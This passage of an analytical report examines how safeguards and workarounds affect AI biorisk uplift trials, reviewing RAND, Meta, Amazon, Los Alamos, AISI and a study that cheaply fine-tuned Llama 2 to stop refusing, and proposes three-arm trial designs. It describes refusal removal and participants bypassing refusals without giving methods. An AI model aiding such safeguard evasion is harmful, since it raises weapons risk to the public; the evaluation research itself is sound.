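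## Trials by Meta, Amazon, RAND and Los Alamos

Readers have to infer from scattered remarks in Zhang and colleagues' paper that the models had safeguards. Most other published trials give even less information about safeguards. Meta, Amazon, Los Alamos National Laboratory and the UK's AI Security Institute published results without stating which safeguards were on. RAND, however, described its models' refusals in some detail.

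### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which researchers played attackers planning to use a biological weapon. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios, whose attackers included a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet plus one of two models, which RAND calls LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

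Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores into a "viability" score using the geometric mean, the square root of their product. This makes sense because a plan that nobody could carry out isn't viable, even if its biology is sound. A plan with 5 for biology and 1 for operations gets √5, or about 2.2, while an ordinary average would give it 3.

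| Average score | Internet only | With LLM A | With LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with models averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

With only four teams in the control arm, RAND could have detected a difference of about one point. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22, but that estimate is probably too low. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so getting from 1.0 to 0.22 would take (1/0.22)², or about 21 times as many teams.

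RAND states that it did not test models without guardrails, so its result estimates S − C, the post-mitigation uplift. It withheld the models' names to keep readers from drawing conclusions about particular products, so readers cannot look up what protections those products had in 2023. The teams used a custom chat interface and could write their own system instructions, so they may have met fewer refusals than ordinary customers did. All the teams received a short guide that included advice on workarounds.

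Even so, LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Mouton and colleagues think this probably explains why the LLM A teams scored much like the internet-only teams. If people in an AI arm stop using the AI, the trial compares two groups that are both working without it.

Mouton and colleagues conclude that planning a biological attack "lies beyond the existing capability frontier of LLMs". This, RAND's main conclusion, is hard to accept as written, because LLM A's refusals don't show what it could have done without them.

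The evidence from LLM B is better. The model discussed attacks more readily, and one team reported getting around its safeguards easily, yet the teams using it had the lowest average viability score. The team that said it had got the information it needed from LLM B received the lowest score of the 12. Poor answers seem to have been a bigger problem there than refusals, although the safeguards still slowed at least one team, which sometimes needed four or five attempts to get a reply.

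The LLM A teams also complained most about refusals on biology, and they scored below the control teams on biology but above them on operations. Neither difference in the averages was statistically significant, and the biology average combines one team that scored 3 points below its internet-only counterpart with another that scored 2 points above, so this pattern is weak evidence that safeguards affected the scores.

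### The team that knew how to get past safeguards

When the main teams struggled to get help from the models, RAND added a team of people skilled at workarounds and gave them LLM B. This team's plan scored 5.24, the highest of all, compared with 3.57 for the internet-only team in the same scenario.

The comparison was not fair. The added team started and finished late, so four experts scored its plan instead of eight, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point from its score would leave about 4.7, below the 5.11 that one of the ordinary LLM A teams achieved. More importantly, the chat logs and interviews suggested that skill with workarounds did not explain the team's high score. The team did well on biology because it read the scientific literature carefully, and it didn't rely on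 the model for its main tactics.

RAND also added two teams with little experience with either biology or language models. They scored 2.12 and 1.25, but no similar team worked with the internet alone, so these scores don't show whether the models helped or hindered them.

Mouton and colleagues recognised that future models without guardrails might be more capable and more willing to help. OpenAI found some uplift when RAND had not, and gave as one possible reason that its experts had a model that didn't refuse.

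### Meta's trial before releasing Llama 3

Meta published Llama 3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a trial in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in relevant fields, and others had some training and practical experience. Control teams had the internet, while the others also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. This setup was much better than the one OpenAI gave its experts.

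Experts scored each plan on four stages of an attack. Meta found no significant uplift overall, with either of the two model sizes it tested, or in the chemical or biological scenarios taken separately. It concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

Meta doesn't give the scores or the number of teams in its biological trial, though it reports that its cyberattack trial had 62 volunteers. It says that it ran a pilot and a power analysis, which calculates how many participants a trial needs, and that the sample was large enough. But whether a sample is large enough depends on the size of effect the researchers want to detect, which Meta also leaves out. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether "no significant uplift" means almost no difference or a sizeable one among a few teams.

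Meta also does not state which safeguards the teams faced. Llama 3 had refusal training, and Meta released it with a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, which covers weapons among other subjects. In Meta's English-language tests, using Llama Guard on both requests and answers cut harmful responses by 86% but roughly doubled the number of harmless requests that went unanswered. If Llama Guard was running during the trial, it could have blocked a lot of useful help.

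The teams most likely had the ordinary refusal-trained model without the Llama Guard classifier. Both parts of this are guesses, because Meta lists the tools it gave the teams without mentioning the classifier, and it doesn't mention making a version of the model without refusals.

The gap matters more for Llama 3 than it would for a model that stays on its developer's servers. A company that hosts its model controls the safeguards and can strengthen them later. Because Meta published Llama 3's weights, someone planning an attack can leave out Llama Guard and train away the model's refusals, and Meta can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. If refusals lowered the scores in Meta's trial, the results could understate how much Llama 3 would help an attacker who removed them.

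### The same people with and without refusals

Removing refusals was already cheap nine months before Meta's paper. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's earlier Llama 2 with a version that other developers had spent about $200 training not to refuse. The researchers spent about $20 more training this unrestricted version, which they called "Spicy", on virology papers, but this did not noticeably improve it.

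Seventeen people, from non-experts to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours trying to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. They used the ordinary "Base" model and Spicy side by side, and were told to make their pretended bad intentions obvious. Base almost always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful.

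Although the same people used both versions, the comparison doesn't directly measure H − S, the effect of the safeguards. The two conditions were not separate, because participants could use either model's answer to write their next question, and one person used advice from Spicy to get past Base's refusals. The instruction to be openly malicious also made the gap about as wide as it could be. Gopal and colleagues did this on purpose, to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, but a real attacker would have good reason to lie. The researchers themselves say that Base had the same capabilities as Spicy and that a user who worked hard enough could draw them out.

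The bigger gap is the lack of a group that worked with only the internet, so the exercise can't show whether Spicy was better than a search engine. Nobody obtained enough information to get the virus, although one person came very close. Participants lost considerable time to facts and citations that the models made up. The researchers acknowledged that online sources and scientific papers already contained enough information to map out several routes.

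A critic made this objection online, and one of the authors replied that the paper's main claim concerned future models. The author thought Llama 2 probably did help more than a search engine but was quite uncertain, and suggested that a controlled study like the one RAND was then running could help answer the question. RAND's study had a control group but left out models without guardrails, so it couldn't show whether a model like Spicy helps more than a search engine.

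Gopal and colleagues therefore had H and S but no C, while RAND had C and S but no H. Neither study can supply what the other lacks, because they used different models, tasks and people. The 2023 exercise establishes only that a few hundred dollars could turn a model that refused into one that tried to help. That is a strong reason for a trial of open weights to test the version without refusals.

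### Amazon's trial with nearly 800 people

Amazon says its risk evaluations of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite both included "uplift studies", but of the chemical and biological weapons evaluations, only the one for Nova 2.0 Lite seems to have been an uplift study.

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) report that an outside evaluator, Nemesys Insights, gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts score the answers. No participants attempted a task with or without the model. The safeguards were clearly on, because Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. But it answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely shouldn't have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy.

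Nemesys then ran a much larger study of Nova 2.0 Lite. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* that it had nearly 800 participants, about five times as many as Active Site's trial. The study found a meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks, which use radioactive material, and Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. The model stayed below Amazon's risk threshold in the chemical, biological and nuclear domains.

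Amazon reports the study in a single paragraph that gives no scores, tasks, time limits or group sizes and doesn't describe the control group. The study had so many participants that it could have produced one of the most precise estimates of uplift available, but readers can't derive an estimate from that paragraph.

Amazon doesn't state the configuration either. But it writes that the chemical, biological and nuclear results confirm "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which strongly suggests that those systems were on.

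Even if the safeguards were active, the results don't confirm that they worked, because Amazon reports no group that used the model without them. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert average, which is some evidence that it knew useful biology. But the score doesn't show how much the model would help someone plan an attack.

The radiological result is easier to interpret. If the safeguards were on, people gained meaningful help despite them, so strengthening the safeguards was right. Amazon doesn't report repeating the study afterwards, so the size of the remaining uplift is unknown.

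### The Los Alamos laboratory pilot

The Los Alamos task was harmless enough that the missing configuration probably makes little difference. In *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) described how researchers there tested GPT-4o's ability to help people with standard laboratory work. The pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also began with a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to ChatGPT o1 and encouraged people to use its "deep research" mode.

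Ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work took part, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet alone. They had to insert a piece of DNA into common laboratory bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The procedure took three days, and participants could try it twice.

| Outcome | ChatGPT o1 and internet | Internet only |
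|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The largest gap, on the first attempt, could easily be due to chance. If the same four people would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small to support statistical conclusions.

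The paper states that OpenAI provided the access and that two of its staff gave technical help, but not whether the model had its usual safeguards. The name "ChatGPT o1" and the deep research mode suggest the ordinary product, but OpenAI could have changed the settings on the accounts it supplied. Either way, S and H were probably close, as in Active Site's trial, because the procedure was routine and the materials were harmless.

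Any refusals might not have shown up in the results. When participants got stuck, an expert offered help, which could include help writing another prompt. A participant whose request the model refused could have received this help and continued.

Because participants had so much trouble with equipment, the researchers also suggest that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biological laboratory equipment. If a developer adopted this new safeguard, even a harmless trial like theirs would run into refusals.

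### The UK institute's unexplained configuration

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a larger effect. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, non-experts with AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this odds ratio as "almost five times more likely", which is a mistake unless success was very rare. If 20% of the internet group had written feasible protocols, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of 54%, only 2.7 times as high. AISI gives only the odds ratio, so readers can't calculate the difference in percentage points.

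The news article also says that AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory. AISI itself describes a more limited test, in which it scored protocols against a rubric and had selected ones tried in a laboratory to check the scoring. This is different from having the novices carry out the protocols. Transformer also quotes AISI as finding, in separate internal studies, that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to a model. AISI says it hopes to publish more of that work.

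AISI doesn't name the models behind the 4.7 figure, give the number of participants or say whether safeguards were on. It tests companies' safeguards as well as their models' abilities, so it might have used either safeguarded or helpful-only models. The result shows that the public could already get substantial help with a sensitive task only if the participants had safeguarded models.

### What the reports leave out

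This table separates what each organisation states from what a reader has to infer:

| Study | Stated about safeguards | Most likely configuration |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | No models without guardrails; LLM A refused many questions | Safeguarded |
| Meta, Llama 3 | Nothing about the trial | Refusal training on, Llama Guard off |
| Gopal and colleagues | One version refused and one had training to remove refusals | As stated |
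| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | Results confirm "existing safety systems" | Safeguarded |
| Los Alamos | OpenAI provided access | Safeguarded |
| AISI | Nothing alongside the result | Unknown |

Reviews of the evidence don't supply the missing details. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* includes a table of early studies with columns for sample size, expertise, findings and models tested, but none for safeguards. It lists RAND's models as "Not specified" and doesn't mention that one of them refused many of the questions. A 2025 comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, records that Anthropic's participants had Claude "with safeguards removed". But it lists no uplift trial for Meta or OpenAI, even though both had published one in 2024. It may have counted only newer models.

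Security concerns don't explain the omissions, because an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing whether a model in a past trial could refuse. RAND described refusals without naming its models. The information also takes little space. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* covers the safety classifiers in a seven-word sentence.

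## How refusals and workarounds change the measured uplift

With this many trials published, it is easy to compare those that used helpful-only models with those that used safeguarded ones, but the comparison may not reliably show the effect of safeguards. The table lists the main trials with numerical results. Where an organisation did not clearly state which configuration it used, the table gives the most likely one.

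| Trial | Configuration | Task and time | AI arm against control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, experts | Helpful-only | Written answers, 5 hours | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Probably helpful-only | Written plan, 2 days | 63% against 25% |
| Active Site | Classifiers off, refusal training probably on | Laboratory work, 8 weeks | 5.2% against 6.6% |
| OpenAI, students | Safeguarded | Written answers, 5 hours | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
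| RAND | Safeguarded | Written plan, 7 weeks | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safeguarded | Computer-based tasks, up to 13 hours | About 17% against 5% |
| Los Alamos | Not stated | Laboratory work, 3 days | 4 of 5 people against 3 of 5 |
| AISI | Not stated | Written protocol | 4.7 times the odds |

Comparing the results of these two trials directly would suggest, absurdly, that safeguards make a model more useful to an attacker. The AI arm scored about 2.5 times as high as the control arm in Anthropic's trial, where the AI had no safeguards, and about 3.4 times as high in Zhang and colleagues' trial, where it did.

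The trials differ in almost everything else. Anthropic's participants wrote one long plan and earned marks for each part of it, while many of Zhang and colleagues' questions gave no marks for a partly correct answer. OpenAI's participants had five hours with a 2023 model, and Active Site's had eight weeks with 2025 models. Participants ranged from film graduates to biologists with PhDs.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting uplift as a ratio, which they say allows meaningful comparison between studies that use different measures. A ratio removes the units but not these other differences. Vaccaro and colleagues also complain that companies' tasks, criteria and reporting vary too much for anyone to compare their studies.

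### What people do when a model won't help

How a safeguard changes a trial's result depends on what participants do after a refusal. If the organisers want to estimate H, the success rate with a helpful-only model, nearly every effect of a safeguard makes their estimate too low. If they want to know how much the public version would help a real attacker, their estimate can be too high or too low, because participants may not respond to a refusal as an attacker would.

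The simplest effect of a refusal is that the participant doesn't get an answer, which leaves a gap in the plan. How much this lowers the score depends on the scoring method. Suppose a task has five steps, a participant with a helpful-only model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and a refusal cuts the chance on one step to 50%. If the score is the average across the steps, it falls 8 points, from 90% to 82%. If the participant passes only by getting all five right, the pass rate falls 26 points, from 59% (0.9⁵) to 33% (0.9⁴ × 0.5).

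An overall score can also hide where the losses occurred. On Long-Form Virology, two of the four models refused most or all prompts when working alone. Zhang and colleagues found that the two arms did equally well on the first part, the AI arm did better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth. Refusals on particular parts could produce this pattern, but so could chance in a group of about 15 people, and the researchers don't report refusals for each part.

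Refusals also take up time, which can push S below C because people in the control arm lose no time to them. The loss matters most in short trials. An hour spent rewording requests is a fifth of a five-hour session but less than 1% of the 156 hours that Active Site's participants had. Short trials therefore tend to make safeguards look more effective than they would be against someone with months to spare. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best guess every 30 minutes, and researchers could compare records like these with the chat logs to see whether people stalled after a refusal.

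Some people may give up by abandoning the task, no longer using the model, or avoiding questions they expect it to refuse. Participants in a trial probably give up more easily than a determined attacker would, which would make S an underestimate of what the attacker could achieve. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, most of the people doing written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results, and anyone who had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check could stop. But participants know they are allowed to ask about dangerous biology, whereas an attacker might stop asking for fear that the company would notice. In that case, the trial would overstate the help the attacker gets.

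Discouragement from refusals is hard to detect because frustration alone is a poor measure of how often models refuse. Zhang and colleagues estimate that access to models raised the share of responses expressing frustration by 38.6 percentage points, even though 89.6% of the AI arm gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. They suggest that long-winded answers and occasional failures caused the frustration.

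A vague answer can hinder a participant more than a refusal. A participant who sees a refusal knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a general, harmless answer may accept it and move on. This also lowers S, possibly below C if the participant would have found a better answer by searching. Novices are bad at recognizing a bad answer. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, participants who had models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. Searching for refusal wording, which flagged about 10% of the students' conversations in OpenAI's trial, also misses vague answers. To find them, researchers could send the participants' prompts to a helpful-only version of the model as well and have experts compare the two sets of answers without knowing which is which.

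Participants can also turn to another source, and the effect on S depends on which one. Those who go back to searching the web are doing what the control arm does, so S moves towards C. This probably happened to the RAND teams whose model refused many questions. Those who switch to another company's model may lose almost nothing, so S stays close to H. A trial that offers only one model will therefore overstate the protection its safeguards give against an attacker who can use several. If participants secretly open a different chatbot at home after a refusal, S will be too high as an estimate for the model in the trial. This kind of cheating matters in the AI arm as well as in the control arm, where organisers usually worry about it.

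Low use of the model can have causes other than its safeguards. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Some people don't use chatbots much, and they would lower H as well as S.

Workarounds raise the uplift measured with the safeguarded model (S) back towards the uplift measured with the helpful-only model (H). They may not close the gap completely, since finding one takes time and the resulting answer may be worse. How many participants find one depends heavily on who they are and how the organisers train them. S will underestimate the risk after release if participants know less about workarounds than attackers do, and overestimate it if the organisers recruit people who test chatbots for a living. Attackers can also share methods, so a trial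 that was realistic when it began may understate the risk a year later.

Researchers can't measure these effects by comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't. More knowledgeable participants ask more specific questions, which are more likely to trigger a safeguard when the subject is dangerous. In some trials, the participants who met the most refusals might therefore have the highest scores, even if every refusal lowered their scores.

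### The same safeguards with different users

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on workarounds. In the control arm, 20% of people complete the task (C). With a helpful-only model, 50% would (H). The public version's safeguards block 80% of the people who use it. A quarter of these find a workaround, and 40% of those who do complete the task. The rest of the blocked participants fall back on the internet and succeed 20% of the time, like the control arm. The success rate with the public version is then

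S = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × (0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20%) = 30%

The uplift falls from 30 points with the helpful-only model to 10 points with the public version. Now suppose that 90% of the blocked participants find a workaround:

S = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × (0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 20%) = 40.4%

The uplift is now 20.4 points, about twice as large, although the model and its safeguards are exactly the same.

| Share of blocked participants who find a workaround | S | Uplift (S − C) | Safeguard effect (H − S) |
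|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 6 points | 24 points |
| 25% | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 40.4% | 20.4 points | 9.6 points |
| All | 42% | 22 points | 8 points |

Each extra 10% of blocked participants who find a workaround adds 1.6 points to S. Even if all blocked participants find one, the safeguards still remove 8 points, because participants in this example succeed less often with a workaround than with a model that never refuses.

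These figures rest on several assumptions:

- Blocked and unblocked participants are equally able.
- Finding a workaround has nothing to do with ability.
- Safeguards either block a person or have no effect, so nobody gets a merely vaguer answer.
- People who fall back on the internet lose no time and are not discouraged.
- Apart from its safeguards, the public version is as capable as the helpful-only one.

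Real trials will break most of these assumptions, and the one about lost time makes a big difference. If blocked participants who find no workaround succeed only 10% of the time because they lost an afternoon, S falls from 30% to 24%, and the measured uplift is only 4 points. If they succeed about 3% of the time, the organisers would find no difference between the arms, even though the model could raise the success rate from 20% to 50%.

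### What safeguards do to the sample size

Smaller differences need larger trials. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, with p̄ as their average, a common formula gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 95% power, 1.64 replaces 0.84. With S at 30%, the example needs these numbers:

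| Comparison | Success rates | People per arm, 80% power | People per arm, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only and control (H − C) | 50% and 20% | 39 | 63 |
| Safeguarded and control (S − C) | 30% and 20% | 294 | 485 |
| Helpful-only and safeguarded (H − S) | 50% and 30% | 93 | 153 |

Switching from a helpful-only to a safeguarded model cuts the uplift to a third and makes the trial needed to detect it more than seven times as large. If 90% of blocked participants find workarounds, the safeguarded model's uplift is easier to detect, requiring 79 people per arm at 80% power. But measuring the safeguard effect then requires 421 per arm, because the two models' results are so close.

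Vaccaro and colleagues argue for at least 95% power, since missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. But *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes, after trying out its procedure on volunteers, that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies. It favors a detailed record of success at many points in the task, partly because nobody currently uses these studies to make a yes-or-no decision.

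That last claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, because the company compared the result with a numerical limit when it chose the model's protections. But the researchers are right that a small, detailed study can be useful. Ten people's chat logs can show that a model refuses at a particular step and that some people get past the refusal, but they are too few to show whether safeguards remove 5 points of uplift or 25, which a developer relying on those safeguards needs to know.

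### Why a null result with a safeguarded model is weak evidence

The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants, or 55 per arm in a trial with two equal arms. In the example, a trial of that size would detect the uplift from the helpful-only model about 92% of the time. If participants used the safeguarded model and a quarter of those blocked found workarounds, the trial would detect the uplift only about 23% of the time.

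Suppose that before the trial the organisers think it equally likely that the model is capable (H is 50%) or useless (H is 20%, the same as C). A useless model would give no significant result 95% of the time. If the trial used a helpful-only model and found nothing, the probability that the model is capable should fall from 50% to about 8%:

0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.95) ≈ 8%

With a safeguarded model, the same finding should barely change their minds:

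0.77 ÷ (0.77 + 0.95) ≈ 45%

More participants would not fully solve this problem. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. This is good advice because "no significant uplift" often means only that the trial was small. But if the participants had a safeguarded model, even a trial of 10,000 people can show only that S − C, the uplift from the safeguarded model, is small.

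McCaslin and colleagues similarly point out that readers of a company's report on tests without human participants often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability, weak elicitation, or safeguards that nobody tried hard enough to get past. A company that publishes results only for the safeguarded version can make its model look less dangerous than it would be once users find workarounds.

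If people do much better with a safeguarded model than without it, the model is capable enough to help them, and its safeguards did not stop it from doing so.

### When the two versions differ in ability

The formula H − S treats the helpful-only model as the public version with its refusals removed. In practice, the two models often differ in other ways, and either can be more capable.

The helpful-only version may be weaker if removing its refusals damaged other abilities or if it comes from an early snapshot. It may also lack tools that customers have, such as web browsing. Any of these problems would make H too low, and therefore the safeguard effect too low as well.

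The helpful-only version can also be stronger for reasons unrelated to refusals. Participants may have higher usage limits than ordinary customers, or be able to let the model reason for longer. The public product's system instructions may ask for short answers, which would lower scores on a rubric that rewards detail. Developers can also give a test version extra training in biology. In these cases, H overestimates what the public version would do without its safeguards, although it may still be a fair estimate of what a well-resourced attacker could get from an open-weight model.

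One way to check whether refusals explain H − S is to test the helpful-only and safeguarded versions on questions that neither refuses. The questions should require the same skills as the trial's tasks, such as planning an experiment or finding the fault in a failed one, but involve harmless organisms. Both versions need the same tools, the same system instructions apart from any refusal policy, and the same time to reason. The questions must also be hard enough to separate the versions, since two models that both score 95% could still differ on harder work. Graders should not know which version wrote each answer. If the versions score about the same, refusals probably explain most of H − S.

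Automated questions don't show how people will use a model, so a better check is to include a harmless task in the trial itself. The safeguard effect is then roughly

(H − S on the sensitive task) − (H − S on the harmless task)

Suppose 50% of the helpful-only group and 30% of the safeguarded group complete a sensitive task, while 60% and 65% complete a harmless one. The helpful-only model seems to be 5 points weaker in general, so the safeguards reduced completion of the sensitive task by about 25 points rather than the observed 20. This estimate assumes that the difference in ability is the same for both tasks. It is also wrong if the safeguarded model wrongly refuses parts of the harmless task, so researchers need to count refusals there too. The correction also adds uncertainty, which in a small trial could easily be larger than 5 points.

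### Safeguards that change during a study

Unlike a drug, a chatbot may change during a trial. Paskov and colleagues identified nine methodological problems from 16 interviews conducted in July and August 2025. They judged only the risk of the model changing mid-study to be specific to language models, with little or no precedent in earlier kinds of trial.

Paskov and colleagues' clearest example comes from a cybersecurity researcher who saw refusals increase after the provider updated the model under the same name. The team could no longer get the earlier version. The researcher warned that anyone who runs a three-month study without noticing such an update is "comparing apples and oranges". The interviews can't show how common this problem is. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they approached, and only one worked at an AI company, where staff would be most likely to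 know about unannounced changes.

Paskov and colleagues distinguish changes that affect all participants equally from those that don't. If everyone in the AI arm gets the update at the same time, the comparison with the control arm can still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. Suppose that in the invented trial the safeguards block 40% of people in the first month and 80% in the second, so S falls from 40% to 30%. If equal numbers take part in each month, the overall S is 35%, a success rate that neither version of the product had.

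Updating a model's safeguards during a trial can produce a false finding if the update affects some groups or tasks more than others. If the organisers test novices in the first month and biologists in the second, and the safeguards become stricter in between, the update will lower only the biologists' scores. The trial may then seem to show that biologists gain less from the model. Similarly, if participants start with easy tasks and move on to sensitive ones, an update halfway through the trial could make the later tasks look harder than they are.

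The product is more likely to change during a longer study, although longer studies are also more realistic. A trial running when Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, for example, would have tested two very different products. Researchers usually hear about new models, as when Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5, but providers often don't announce changes to filters or system instructions.

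The practitioners' main suggestion was for developers to keep a fixed version available for the length of a study and label both the model and its configuration. The configuration label matters because a provider can make a product much stricter by changing only its classifiers or system instructions. Outside researchers can't arrange this without the developer's help, but they can send the same test prompts every day and count the refusals. If the count jumps from 10 in 100 to 30 in 100, they can analyse the results before and after that date separately. Running all the arms at the same time, with each type of participant spread evenly over the study, also prevents an update from affecting one group more than another.

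### A trial with three arms

The most direct way to measure C, S and H is to randomly assign people from one pool to the internet alone, the internet plus the public version, or the internet plus a helpful-only version. Everyone does the same tasks in the same place with the same amount of time. Both AI arms get the same interface, tools and training. OpenAI's GPT-4o trial had roughly this structure.

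Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend three conditions, but theirs are a person alone, the model alone, and the two together. That design shows whether people add anything to what the model can do by itself. It doesn't separate H from S, and a refusal in the model-only condition would look like a lack of ability.

For a fair comparison, the organisers should vet everyone before assigning them to groups, so that the people given the helpful-only version are no different from the rest. Participants will know that they have a chatbot but don't need to know which version, although a refusal may reveal it. The groups should work separately, because one person with the helpful-only version could pass its answers to everyone else. The organisers should register H − S in advance as one of the main results, to avoid a dispute like the one over OpenAI's choice of statistical test.

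With the example's success rates and 80% power for each comparison, equal arms would need 294 people each, or 882 in total. They need to be this large because the difference between S and C is small. If those two arms keep 294 people each, the helpful-only arm needs only about 60 to be compared with both. This reduces the total to about 650 and gives far fewer people access to a model that answers everything. If the organisers mainly want to measure H − C and H − S, they could use 93 people per arm, or 279 in total, but they would then have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 10-point uplift from the public version. Correcting for multiple comparisons would increase all of these sample sizes.

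A fourth arm could use the classifier-off model, whose score is M. The safeguard effect then splits into two parts:

H − S = (H − M) + (M − S)

H − M is the effect of refusal training, and M − S is the effect of the classifiers. A developer might want to know these effects before loosening either safeguard, but each is smaller than the combined effect, H − S, and so takes even more participants to measure.

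### Testing the safeguards separately

Few organisations can run a trial with 650 people for every model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on early best practices for safety evaluations recommends testing both the underlying model and the complete system, since doing both helps to show how well the safeguards work. A cheaper way to apply this to uplift could be to run a two-arm trial with a helpful-only model, then test the safeguards without new participants.

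In the example, the two-arm trial needs only 78 people. The developer keeps their conversations and sends the same requests to the public version to see how many it blocks or answers vaguely. Specialists then spend a fixed amount of time trying to get past the safeguards. The results replace the invented 80%, 25% and 40% in the formula for S. Because the share of people who would find a workaround is the hardest number to estimate, the developer should report a range. If the true share is between 25% and 90%, S is between 30% and 40.4%, and the uplift is between 10 and 20.4 points.

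Researchers can estimate the effect of safeguards by replaying requests from a helpful-only trial to a safeguarded model and having specialists look for workarounds, but this method relies on assumptions about how people would behave instead of measuring it. Someone using a model that never refuses has no reason to word requests carefully, so replaying them will probably exaggerate how much the safeguards would block. A replayed conversation also stops being realistic after the first refusal, because a real user would have written something different next. Specialists may find workarounds that most novices would miss, or find them much faster.

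Even so, separate testing is probably the better routine choice, because safeguards change more often than anyone can repeat a human trial. Suppose the developer loosens its classifiers so that they block 50% of people instead of 80%. The developer could measure this change within days by replaying the saved conversations. If a quarter of blocked people still find workarounds, the estimate of S rises from 30% to 37.5%. A three-arm trial would have to start again with new participants. An occasional three-arm trial would still be a valuable check on the method. If the estimate for the public version is 30% and real participants achieve 45%, the developer knows that its assumptions about blocked users are wrong.

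## Risk estimates before and after safeguards

The pre-mitigation risk estimate mainly helps a developer decide how strongly to protect a new model, and the post-mitigation estimate mainly helps it decide whether to release the model.

If people gain a lot from a helpful-only model (H − C is large), the product needs strong safeguards. The developer also needs to protect the model's weights, because a thief would get the model without its classifiers or monitoring. The developer can't tell from the public version's score whether these protections are necessary, since the score may be low only because the safeguards are working.

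Whether a release is acceptable depends on the risk that remains with safeguards on, so a model that would be dangerous without them can still be acceptable to release. If the uplift measured without safeguards is small, that result can be enough to decide on release, because safeguards rarely make a model more useful to an attacker. The developer still has to find out how much the safeguards reduce a large uplift before deciding.

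### OpenAI's two scores, and what replaced them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) called for rating each model's risk both before and after mitigations. Staff would rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would run the same evaluations on versions with and without mitigations, and for the pre-mitigation rating they would include versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse "without any mitigations in place".

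| Rating | Rule |
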